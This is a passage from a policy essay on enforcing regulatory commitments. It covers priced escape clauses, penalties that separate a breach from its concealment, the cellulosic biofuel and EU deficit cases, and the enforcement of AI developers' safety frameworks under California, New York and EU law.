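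The price also lets the agency tell the second and third firms apart, which it could not do by escalating sanctions. The firm whose compliance is worth having stays, and the firm whose compliance wastes 12 a period pays to leave. If most of an industry pays to leave, the government has good reason to revise the rule for everyone.

The price works because it equals the benefit the public loses. At a price of 4, the second firm would leave, and the public would lose 8 so that the firm could save 6. At a price of 25, the third firm would not pay, and with a penalty of 8.9 it would go back to breaking the rule silently.

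These results assume that the agency detects every breach. If it detects only one in four and collects one penalty per detected breach, the penalty must be about 35.6 to have the same effect. If the law caps the penalty at 5, the agency could charge at most about 1.1 for leaving, and every firm in the table would pay that and leave. An agency that cannot detect breaches will benefit little from an escape clause until it finds a rule it can check, as governments did for tankers.

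A firm decides whether to pay for release from a rule based on its own costs, which may differ from society's. Suppose obeying would cost a firm 20 because customers would switch to rivals that are not bound by the rule. The rivals would gain much of what the firm lost, so releasing the firm because it is willing to pay 8 could be a mistake. The price is also hard to set when the harm is irreversible or nobody can estimate it, and a rich firm might buy the right to do something that no payment could repair. In those cases, the agency can set a condition other than payment, such as suspending the risky activity for as long as the firm is released from the rule.

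### Revision and retreat

A firm or an agency can abandon a commitment through formal, lawful revisions, as the American savings and loan regulator did with its capital rules. Four conditions help distinguish a genuine revision from this kind of retreat.

A firm should obey the old commitment until the revised one takes effect. Otherwise the revision is an excuse for a breach that has already happened. If a commitment applies only in an emergency, the firm should also make any revision before it knows that the emergency has arrived. For example, a mining company that has promised to evacuate a pit when gas reaches a certain limit should not raise the limit while the alarm is ringing, even if the old one was too cautious. It can evacuate and then argue for a better limit.

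The firm should publish the new text and its reasons, as some laws now require of AI developers that change their safety frameworks. It should give enough detail for an outsider to dispute those reasons, including what it tried, what that cost and why it did not work. The Californian scrubber agreement would not have met this standard, because officials would discuss it only by telephone and other firms could not learn from it.

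Someone other than the firm should judge whether the substitute protects people as well as the old commitment did. Under enforced self-regulation, the agency does this. If no agency has the authority, the firm can appoint an outside expert, preferably one it cannot dismiss for an unwelcome answer. The judge should compare results and leave the choice of method open, since a different method may work better, as it did in California. If no substitute offers equal protection, giving up the commitment may still be right when its burdens far outweigh its benefits. But the firm should then say that it is offering less protection and accept any penalty for withdrawing.

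The revised commitment should have a review date. From June 2001, UK government policy required departments to review major regulations within three years of introducing them. Reviewers need a measure of results chosen in advance, or they will have only the firm's account of how well the change worked. They should also be able to restore the old rule, which is easier if the firm has kept the equipment and staff it would need.

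### The worry about empty promises

A promise is useful because other people can rely on it when keeping it becomes inconvenient. If a firm can revise its commitments whenever they start to cost money, critics can reasonably say that it has promised only to do what it would have done anyway. Publishing each revision does not fully address this criticism, because a firm can openly abandon a commitment through a series of small revisions, each with a plausible reason.

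A notice period is a common safeguard, but it doesn't separate the firms that need release from those that don't. Suppose a firm in the numerical game can leave for free after obeying for four more periods. Giving notice then costs a firm about 3.4 times its cost per period, while staying forever costs 10 times its cost per period. All three firms would therefore give notice, including the one whose cost of obeying is 2. Notice gives other people time to prepare or object, but only a price that doesn't depend on a firm's own cost of obeying will make the first two firms stay.

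Forbidding revision can also cause problems. Firms that cannot change an impractical commitment may break it quietly, as many fishermen did, and others will promise less in the first place. A rigid rule can also prevent improvement. For example, governments could not have added equipment rules for tankers if they had treated the discharge limits as final.

The objection is strongest when the firm drafts the change, approves it and faces no penalty for it. Outsiders are then right to rely on the commitment only as far as they trust the firm. They can rely on it more if a separate body must approve any change that weakens it, while the firm can still strengthen it without approval. The approving body should compare each new version with both the original and the previous one, so that it notices when small concessions add up.

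## Punishing the breach

Some firms will break a commitment without trying to revise it first. If the rule was poor, the case for punishing them is weaker, but in breaking a bad rule, firms sometimes do things that would be wrong under any rule.

### What a poor rule does not excuse

Concealment is the clearest example of conduct that deserves punishment even when a rule is impossible to follow, because the rule may force a firm into a breach but doesn't force the firm to hide it. A skipper who leaves fish out of his logbook deprives scientists of a record of the catch and officials of evidence that the rule is failing. If the agency fines everyone who confesses, he can fairly reply that an honest entry would have brought a fine for something he could not avoid. An agency that wants to punish concealment must therefore treat firms that report their breaches better than firms that hide them.

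False statements do further damage because other people act on them. If a plant reports clean results for a test it never ran, its neighbors may go on drinking the water, and their risk is the same whether or not the testing schedule was badly designed.

Serious harm can also justify punishment. A workshop that opens one tin of solvent a month can fairly object to installing powerful ventilation, but one that uses 40 drums a month and makes its workers ill cannot. The agency can ask whether a better-drafted rule would still have forbidden what the firm did. If so, the firm has no grounds for complaint, because the actual rule also forbade it and the firm had fair notice.

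Repeated breaches are harder to interpret, because a firm facing an impossible rule will break it every time. But by the fifth breach, the firm knows it cannot comply and has had time to ask for an exemption, try other equipment or cut back the activity. The agency can hold those missed opportunities against the firm.

Finally, a firm may refuse to do the part of its commitment that is practical. Suppose a device that would prevent 100 tons of pollution is impractical, but the firm could prevent 60 tons by spending $300,000 and declines. The agency can fairly take at least the $300,000 the firm saved, because a smaller penalty would leave the firm better off than rivals that did what they could. The agency must first have told the firm that it would accept the substitute, because a firm that fears having to pay for both will hesitate to buy either.

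### One penalty for the breach and another for hiding it

An agency can punish concealment more heavily than the breach itself. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the gap should be. In their model, people decide whether to do something that benefits them and harms others. The authority examines each person with probability *p* and makes anyone it catches pay *s*, so someone who hides the act expects to pay *p* × *s*. People can instead report themselves and pay a smaller sum, *r*, with no examination.

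People will report only if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. Kaplow and Shavell show that the authority does best by setting *r* equal to *p* × *s*, because if *r* were lower, the authority could examine fewer people and still receive the same reports.

Suppose the penalty for a hidden breach is $1 million and the agency inspects one firm in five, always finding a breach if there is one. A firm that reports its own breach should then pay $200,000. A firm that would gain $150,000 from the breach will comply, and one that would gain $250,000 will not, just as if the agency had never invited reports. But the agency needs fewer inspections. If 10 firms in 100 break the rule, it can skip those 10 and inspect 18 of the other 90. It also learns of all 10 breaches instead of about two.

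In this example, the firm pays $200,000 for the breach and another $800,000 if it hid the breach. American law already separates the two penalties in some cases. Kaplow and Shavell cite a federal statute that punishes a firm for failing to report a release of hazardous substances, apart from any penalty for the release. They also cite hit-and-run laws, which make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. If the rule turns out to be impractical, the agency can drop the penalty for the breach and keep the penalty for hiding it.

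| | Firm reports the breach | Agency discovers a hidden breach |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is worth its cost | $200,000 | $1 million |
| The rule is impractical | Nothing | $800,000 |

A firm that breaks an impractical rule then expects to pay $160,000 if it hides the breach and nothing if it reports it. If the firm thinks there is only an even chance that the agency will agree the rule is impractical, reporting costs $100,000 on average and hiding costs $180,000, so it should still report. The agency should not waive the $200,000 for everyone, though, because a firm that was merely unwilling to comply could then break any rule and avoid the penalty by reporting the breach.

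The discount should shrink as the evidence against the firm grows. Once inspectors hold documents that make discovery 90 per cent likely, a firm that confesses should pay $900,000. Kaplow and Shavell would similarly give a large reduction to someone who confesses when the police know little and a small one when they already have a strong case.

They give three reasons why people still hide their offenses. The reduction for confessing may be too small, which they thought was common. People may underestimate the penalty or the chance of paying it. And some people know that the authority is unlikely to find them. In the example, a firm that puts its chance of discovery at 5 per cent expects to lose only $50,000 by hiding, so it will not pay $200,000 to confess. The agency would have to raise the penalty for a hidden breach to $4 million, or inspect more often where hiding is easiest.

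An agency can also overestimate how many breaches its inspectors find. If they miss half of the breaches at the firms they visit, hiding a breach costs a firm $100,000 on average, so no firm will report one when the charge for reporting is $200,000. Officials might mistake the lack of reports for compliance.

Kaplow and Shavell's mathematical model shows what calculating people would do. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the reasoning also applies to private arrangements, such as an employer treating workers who admit to pilfering more leniently than those it catches. A customer or industry body could use the same scheme for a promise that no statute backs.

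### Penalties for not using a fuel that hardly existed

Treating honest firms more leniently helps only if the enforcer accepts that a firm could not comply. In 2007, the US Congress passed a requirement for oil refiners to use cellulosic biofuel, which is made from switchgrass, farm waste and similar materials. No plant was producing the fuel commercially at the time, but the law required 100 million gallons in 2010, 250 million in 2011 and 500 million in 2012.

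Congress had allowed for a shortfall. Each year, the EPA had to project how much cellulosic biofuel the industry would make and reduce the requirement to that amount. It had to base the projection on an estimate by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), which compiles the government's energy statistics. The table's figures come from the court case that followed, *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), except for actual production in 2012, which Courthouse News reported.

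| Millions of gallons | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA estimate | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| EPA projection | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Actual production | 0 | 0 | 0.022 at most |

The requirement applied even to refiners who could not buy the fuel. UNC School of Law's *D.C. Circuit Reviews EPA’s 2012 Renewable Fuel Standard Rule* explains that the industry had to meet the required volume or buy credits, and the court noted that refiners who fell short faced fines. A refiner could carry a shortfall into the following year, but one that did so in 2010 would have found no fuel to buy in 2011 either.

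The EPA's figures for 2011 and 2012 were higher than the EIA's partly because the two agencies treated new plants differently. For 2012, the EIA assumed that a commercial plant would run at 25 per cent of capacity in its first year, while the EPA relied on the owners' expected start-up dates. The EPA also said that it was weighing the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry", and that a low figure could depress the market for the fuel.

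The American Petroleum Institute sued, and in January 2013 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the 2012 projection. The judges allowed the EPA to depart from the EIA's estimate and use information from producers, but objected that the agency had deliberately preferred to guess too high when Congress had asked for a prediction of what would happen.

The EPA could point to earlier cases in which courts had upheld technology-forcing standards, which require something that industry has yet to invent. In 2002 the same court approved one for diesel engines, saying that an agency need only identify the main steps towards the technology and give plausible reasons to think industry could complete them in time. But in those cases the penalties fell on the industry that had the expertise to solve the problem. Refiners were only customers of the biofuel producers, and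 the judges summarized the EPA's approach as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers."

The EPA's worry was reasonable, since investors may not build plants if they doubt anyone will have to buy the fuel. But fining refiners gave them no way to produce it. When nobody can yet keep a commitment, a penalty makes sense only if it falls on someone who can develop the means to keep it.

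The court, however, let the EPA keep the 2012 rule's full requirement for advanced biofuels, a wider category that includes cellulosic biofuel, because imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could plausibly make up the shortfall. Refiners could obtain those fuels, although they might have preferred not to pay for them.

### Fines that ministers would not impose

Some penalties fail because nobody is willing to use them. Baldwin and Black give the example of revoking a major utility's licence, a sanction so severe that even the threat may not be credible. The European Union had a similar problem with its limits on government borrowing.

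EU member states have agreed to keep budget deficits within 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) and debt within 60 per cent, according to the Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure*. The rules enforcing these limits are called the Stability and Growth Pact. When a deficit is too high, the European Commission reports on it. The member states' finance ministers, meeting as the Council, can then recommend a correction, give formal notice, and finally impose fines. In the early 2000s, the penalties could reach 0.5 per cent of GDP in a year.

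*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* dates the Commission's report on Germany to November 2002 and its report on France to April 2003. On 25 November 2003, the Commission asked ministers to move both countries towards formal notice. Mondaq's *ECJ Overturns Council Suspension of Deficit Proceedings Against Germany and France* (2004) reports that the proposal did not win a majority. Ministers instead suspended the proceedings and welcomed both governments' promise to bring their deficits below 3 per cent in 2005.

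The Commission sued, and in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension and the changes ministers had made to their earlier recommendations. It declared the Commission's complaint about the ministers' failure to give notice inadmissible. Ministers could therefore decline to act, but could not openly suspend the procedure in a way the treaty did not provide for. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels research institute, told the broadcaster VOA that the Council still had the last word on fines.

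Governments revised the Pact through the proper procedure in 2005. From then on, any economic contraction, not only a severe recession, could excuse a temporary deficit above 3 per cent, and countries could get more time to correct their deficits. Economists had good arguments for this, since cutting spending in a slump can deepen it. But France and Germany had already broken the old rule, so the revision also looked like a concession to two large members.

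There have been few fines since then. The Council fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. In 2016, it found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, but it set their fines at zero.

Ministers are reluctant to impose fines partly because the fines are so large, and a fine adds to the deficit it is supposed to cure. Ministers also judge one another and may need the same leniency later, which a smaller fine would not change. If governments think there is a 1 per cent chance that ministers will impose a €4 billion fine, the expected fine is €40 million. A €200 million fine with an even chance of being imposed has an expected value of €100 million.

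The EU reformed its fiscal rules again in 2024, partly to promote effective enforcement, according to the European Parliament's *The EU framework for fiscal policies*. The fines are still large, at a billion euros or more every six months for Italy, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Stability Pact sanctions over a billion every six months*, which calls them theoretical. Aris (2026), in *Bulgaria the latest addition to the EU’s Excessive Deficit Club*, reported that ten member states were already under the excessive deficit procedure in May 2026. Ministers added Bulgaria in July and told it to bring its deficit below 3 per cent by 2029, Eunews (2026) reports. Without fines, it is difficult to tell whether so many breaches mean that the limit is impractical or that governments have learned that breaking it has few consequences.

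John Braithwaite has also accepted limits on the idea that a harsher peak makes the rest of the pyramid work better. His *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues which found that nonviolent resistance to governments is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. He concludes that the idea fails in some settings where the last resort is violence. Fines differ from violence, but in both cases the drawbacks of severity can outweigh the extra pressure.

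### Punishment that people think unfair

Even a penalty of the right size can backfire if people don't think the offense was serious. Christine Parker's *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006) describes this problem in Australia's enforcement of cartel law, which bans competing firms from secretly fixing prices or dividing up customers. She argues that deterrence alone often fails to build businesses' commitment to the law, because it does not address whether they think the conduct is wrong. Responsive regulators therefore add moral condemnation to the penalty.

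The trap occurs when the law lacks political support. Companies then regard the condemnation as unfair, which is likely to reduce their long-term compliance. Big businesses may also lobby to weaken the regulator. Parker says most regulators will avoid that conflict by enforcing the law softly, and therefore ineffectively. *What Do Australian Businesses Really Think of the ACCC* (Parker and Nielsen, 2025) reports that in 2002 and 2003 the heads of some of Australia's biggest companies regularly and publicly called the competition regulator and its chairman "unfair, unjust and immoral".

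Impractical rules seem especially likely to lead regulators into this trap. The safest response is to punish conduct that people condemn even if they disagree with the rule. Someone who sees no harm in landing over-quota cod may still object to a merchant who sells it under another name. This will not always work, because people who sympathize with a breach may also forgive the lies told to cover it.

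Regulators can also try persuasion first. As Parker explains, John Braithwaite expects coercion to seem more legitimate after an agency has tried dialogue. An agency that has listened to complaints about a rule can explain why it still decided to enforce it.

Parker's example also shows why an agency should not take resentment as proof that a rule is bad. Firms can obey a ban on price-fixing simply by not fixing prices, and chief executives who dislike the ban may be defending their profits. If the rule is worth having, the agency should build public support for it.

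### Should penalties follow harm or cooperation?

Baldwin and Black report that Karen Yeung thinks basing punishment on cooperation sacrifices proportionality and consistency to a "relentless quest for effective compliance". Suppose one factory poisons a river and apologizes, while another files a form late and argues about it. An agency that considers only cooperation would punish the second factory more.

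An agency can meet much of this objection by basing the range of penalties on harm and choosing the penalty within that range according to cooperation. For instance, it might charge between $1 million and $2 million for poisoning the river and at most $10,000 for the form. The factory that argued could then never pay more than the one that poisoned the river. Baldwin and Black accept that such guidelines help, but warn that they can become costly and bureaucratic, and can settle important policies with little democratic scrutiny.

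Cooperation can also reduce harm. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a firm that reports a toxic spill at once gives others a chance to contain it. A lighter penalty for that firm therefore partly reflects the smaller damage.

The objection is harder to answer when the offense is concealment. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the best penalty for failing to report is the highest possible one, however small the harm, because a high penalty lets the authority inspect less. All guilty people in the model report, so nobody pays the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that real inspectors make mistakes, so innocent people might have to pay, and a lower penalty may then be better.

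Lighter penalties require more inspections, though. If the agency halves the penalty for a hidden breach from $1 million to $500,000, it must inspect two firms in five instead of one in five to keep the expected cost of a breach at $200,000. The extra inspections seem worth paying for when the breach is minor. When the missing report could have hidden something serious, such as months of toxic discharge, the agency can justify a heavier penalty by the harm that the concealment risked.

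Yeung's principle gives a sensible result for many impractical rules. If a breach does no harm, the penalty for the breach itself should be small or nothing, even if the firm complains stubbornly about the rule or is rude to inspectors.

### When one failure could be catastrophic

Baldwin and Black warn against starting at the base of the pyramid when a breach could be catastrophic, but also cite the reply that persuasion should come first wherever possible, because firms that feel fairly treated are more likely to comply voluntarily. That reply is strong for tax returns but weak for reactors, where a single failure could be disastrous.

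Gunningham adds that tit-for-tat suits firms that the regulator deals with often. Regulators who rank firms by risk face a related difficulty. They can measure routine breaches but not rare disasters such as the financial crisis of 2008–09, so a firm may have a clean record until it fails.

The threat of punishment after a disaster is also too weak, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $10 million. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $10 million a year on prevention, even though society would gain if the firm spent up to $100 million.

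One response is to apply the pyramid to the warning signs that come before an accident, such as skipped tests and failed alarms. These are frequent enough for the agency to persuade first and escalate later. If a warning sign suggests immediate danger, the agency can stop the activity at once and decide afterwards whether anyone deserves punishment. When the rule is impractical, a stop order is easier to justify than a fine because it protects people without implying that the firm did wrong.

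An order to stop can still be expensive, and the agency may be mistaken. If a month's halt costs $5 million and an accident would cause $10 billion in harm, the halt is worthwhile when it removes more than a one-in-2,000 chance of the accident.

The cost also gives the firm a reason to hide the warning. Suppose reporting a failed alarm leads to a $5 million halt, and inspectors have a one-in-five chance of finding the failure if the firm stays silent. If they found it, the firm would face the same halt plus a penalty, which would have to exceed $20 million for reporting to be cheaper. With on-site inspectors who would notice nine failures in ten, a $600,000 penalty would be enough.

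## What can be done to an AI developer that breaks its own safety framework

Few AI developers have on-site inspectors, so the people most likely to notice that a developer has broken its safety framework are its own staff, outside evaluators who test its models, and campaign groups that compare its promises with its actions. Until January 2026, no American law obliged a developer to follow its framework, so these people could do little more than complain. California's law now allows penalties for a breach, New York's will from January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

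### The responses available in December 2026

Nobody designed the available responses as an enforcement pyramid, but most of them fit one. The table runs from the mildest to the harshest.

| Response | Who can use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Private talks | Government testing bodies and outside evaluators | Companies usually give access voluntarily |
| Public criticism | Staff, campaign groups, journalists | The company need not answer |
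| Protected whistleblowing | Some employees, under California law | Contractors and many other staff fall outside it |
| Independent audit | Auditors, under Illinois law from 2028 | Auditors check a company against rules it wrote |
| Subpoena | State attorneys general | It produces information, not a remedy |
| Civil penalty for a breach or a false statement | California's attorney general, New York from 2027, the European Commission | California's maximum is $1 million per violation |
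| Court order to change practices | A judge, at an attorney general's request | The state must persuade a court, which takes time |
| Limit on market access | The European Commission | The state laws have no equivalent |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests models for national security risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington research organization, reports that CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. The White House considered making government review compulsory in 2026, but the order it issued in June left review voluntary. Government testers who learn that a company has skipped a safeguard can raise it privately, as a nursing home inspector would, but they can't threaten a penalty if the company does nothing.

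Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants companies to admit embedded evaluators with much the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators could make a breach much harder to hide. But a company that admits them voluntarily can presumably also send them away, which gives them some reason to soften their criticism.

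Campaign groups work from public documents. The Midas Project runs an online dashboard that records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Companies have explained themselves in response to its questions, but Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body can settle a dispute about what a framework requires before a model ships.

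Employees know more than campaigners, and California protects some who speak up. Its law forbids a developer to retaliate against covered employees who report dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority, among others. It mainly covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A California Legislature analysis records that late amendments removed contractors from coverage. The law may therefore not protect a product engineer who sees that colleagues skipped a test, or a contractor who was supposed to run it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that these changes weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

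Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that they can win only a court order and their lawyers' fees. An employee who loses valuable shares by leaving might get little back. Some may be able to recover more in practice, because PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, notes that the new remedies add to California's other whistleblower protections.

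### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its framework rules cover those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), such a developer must write and publish a framework and comply with it. The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

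The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It can weaken the framework as well as strengthen it, without anyone's permission. During those 30 days, it could be following the new version while outsiders still have only the old one.

Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists the failures that can lead to a penalty, including not publishing the required documents, not reporting an incident, and breaking one's own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million, down from $10 million in earlier drafts of the law. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

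SB 53 also prohibits large developers from misstating their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that skips a promised test and then claims to have run it could face one penalty for the breach and another for the lie. This resembles the split penalty derived from Kaplow and Shavell's model, but both penalties have the same low maximum, and the act sets no fixed reduction for developers that confess.

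New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the New York and California laws require identical frameworks. New York adds an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can write rules. If the published duties prove too vague or impossible to carry out, its officials can amend some of the details without going back to the legislature.

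New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The original bill set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million. The higher maximum for repeat violations is a small example of escalation, which California's law lacks. CSIS found that New York's RAISE Act, unlike most comparable laws, has no whistleblower protections, so state officials may hear about fewer breaches.

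Illinois's SB 315 has a similar structure and requires developers to undergo independent audits from 2028. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but then removed it, and New York's removed theirs after fierce opposition. Both states ask developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. An audit could find breaches that staff keep quiet about, and it would let an honest company show that it had kept its word. Gallagher objects that an auditor who checks a company against a thin framework will correctly report that the company complied.

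Incident reports can also reveal a breach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the definition of some kinds of incident to cover only those that cause actual harm. Enforcers who want to act on warning signs before a catastrophe, as the previous section recommended, would need to hear about near misses too.

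### Europe's code and the end of its leniency

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. One way they can show that they do is to sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show the Commission in another way that it complies.

Signatories to the Code's safety chapter write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. When they change the framework, they must record what changed and why, and send the Office the new version within five business days. The Office doesn't have to approve the change in advance, but it can conclude that a weakened framework no longer satisfies the Act. A California official can object only if the developer breaks its framework or misdescribes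 it.

The Code's first year was an example of open tolerance. The AI Office said that it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Officials published the policy, limited it to signatories, and tied it to a date. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines under Article 101 of the Act of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for violating the Act rather than the Code, but the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. It can also fine a developer for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

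The Commission can go further and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. This is the closest AI regulation comes to revoking a licence. Like the fines for governments with excessive deficits, it could be too drastic to use, since withdrawing a popular model would also hurt European businesses that depend on it. A fine of well under 3 per cent might be a more credible threat.

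### The White House Accord

In September 2026, six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the Accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

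No court can enforce the Accord. A company that dropped its external auditor would face criticism, and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty. The Accord also has no equivalent of California's 30-day deadline for explaining a change, so a company could leave quietly or openly without legal penalty.

A developer that signs a voluntary safety commitment could be liable under general laws against deceptive business practices if it falsely tells customers it has kept that commitment. California's attorney general relied on such a law, and on public nuisance law, when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that the company's safety statements were misleading and that it broke its own internal policies. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out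 over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

### Hiding a breach or changing the text

An enforcer who follows the theory would want a silent breach to cost a developer more than an open revision, and both to cost enough that the developer keeps commitments worth keeping. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion has promised a month of testing that would delay a release and cost it $50 million, and officials have a one-in-five chance of discovering a silent breach.

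| What the developer does | Expected penalty in California | Expected penalty in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests, at a cost of $50 million | None | None |
| Openly removes the promise from its framework | None | None, unless the Commission finds the new framework inadequate |
| Skips the tests and claims to have run them | $400,000 | $120 million |

The California figure is based on two assumed violations, the breach and the false claim, at $1 million each. The EU figure is a fifth of this developer's $600 million maximum fine. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so both are upper estimates.

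California's law rightly makes hiding a breach more expensive than openly revising the framework. But revision is free and the penalty for hiding is tiny, so neither gives the developer a financial reason to run the tests. The attorney general would need to prove 250 violations at the full $1 million each for the expected penalty to match the $50 million cost of the tests. If an audit raised the chance of discovery from one in five to four in five, the attorney general would still need to prove about 63.

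The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. It could be large if each untested model, or each day without a safeguard, counted separately. Gallagher compares the $1 million with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. This comparison makes the law look weaker than it is because it leaves out the publicity, legal costs and demands for documents that a lawsuit also brings.

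In Europe the same breach has an expected cost of $120 million, more than twice the cost of the tests. The developer would therefore do better to test, or to persuade the Commission that a different safeguard is as good. This matches the theory, provided companies believe the Commission will impose fines of that size.

The state laws also let a developer promise very little. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to satisfy SB 53, while its more detailed voluntary policy stayed outside the law. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst cited by Gallagher, defends SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards, arguing that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best ones. He may be right, and a law that holds firms to their own promises can avoid many impractical rules, but it can't make them promise enough.

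### A model of pledges between rivals

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used game theory to ask whether voluntary promises can work when companies are racing. In their model, two developers compete for a large prize. Each can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them and move 1.5 times as fast. A developer that skips them risks a disaster, in which it loses everything it has won.

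These figures ignore the small income that developers earn during the race, and assume a prize of 100 and a 60 per cent risk of disaster. The model averages payoffs over time, so winning sooner counts for more. A developer that races ahead of a careful rival expects 40 per cent of 150, which is 60.

| Developer's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 0 |
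| Developer skips precautions | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one Scholz found between firms and regulators. At these speeds, the dilemma arises when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range, developers settle on being careful without any pledge, and below it, racing is better for both in the model.

Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to be careful before the race begins. The pledge binds only if both sides make it. Developers that refuse can take risks without punishment, which Han and colleagues call "honest" unsafe behavior. Developers that pledge and then skip precautions are "dishonest", and either the rival or an outside institution can slow them down.

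A developer that refuses to pledge is worse off if its rival will be careful only when both pledge. The rival stops being careful, so the refuser's payoff is 30 instead of 60. Breaking a pledge also leaves a developer worse off if the punishment is effective. In one version of the model, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. The rival that punishes it slows from 1 to 0.7 but still overtakes it. When punishing slows the rival more, some cheats survive.

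The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing best, to see which strategies would spread. Private and joint interests conflict over a certain range of disaster risk. In the lower part of that range, the most common strategy was to pledge and to punish developers that broke their pledges. Nearer the top, developers were careful without needing a pledge. Where the risk of disaster was low, most developers refused to pledge and took risks. Punishing every unsafe developer, whether or not it had pledged, led to too much caution at low risk.

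The result supports punishing a broken promise more severely than an open refusal to make one, but it depends on the strong assumptions that a developer always learns when its rival has cheated and that punishment begins at once. The modelled punishment, losing two-thirds of one's speed, is also far harsher than a $1 million fine. Nobody can revise a pledge during the race, so the model does not cover commitments that turn out to be impractical halfway through.

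The model's most serious limitation is that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. At a 20 per cent risk, two developers that skip precautions each have an expected payoff of 60, compared with 50 if both are careful, so racing is the better outcome in the model. The ranking would reverse if a disaster also did harm to outsiders equal to the prize. The conclusion that governments should leave honest risk-takers alone therefore applies poorly to the catastrophes that safety frameworks address.

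SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring every large developer to have a framework, whereas a developer in the model can decline to pledge. But a large developer can still write a weak framework, which has much the same effect as not pledging, and its rivals have no agreement that lets them respond in kind.

### Who can act besides the state

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, under which a public interest group would see all the information that the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and be able to sue the firm as the regulator can. They also wanted other groups to be able to compete for this role, so that a firm could not simply win over one group.

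In AI, different people hold parts of these powers. Embedded evaluators may see confidential information, but they cannot sue for a breach of SB 53. Campaign groups can speak freely but see mostly published documents. Developers send summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company to California's emergency services office in confidence. The attorney general can sue, but may not know what to look for. A whistleblower can give the attorney general inside information, so it matters a great deal that SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. Letting a qualified group sue when the attorney general declines would bring the system closer to tripartism, though it could also encourage weak lawsuits from rivals and opponents.

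In *Smart Regulation* (1998), Neil Gunningham and the Australian criminologist Peter Grabosky extended the pyramid to three sides, one each for the state, industry and third parties. Enforcers can escalate on whichever side has a useful sanction, and move to another side when the first has none left.

| Side | Who fills the role for AI | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
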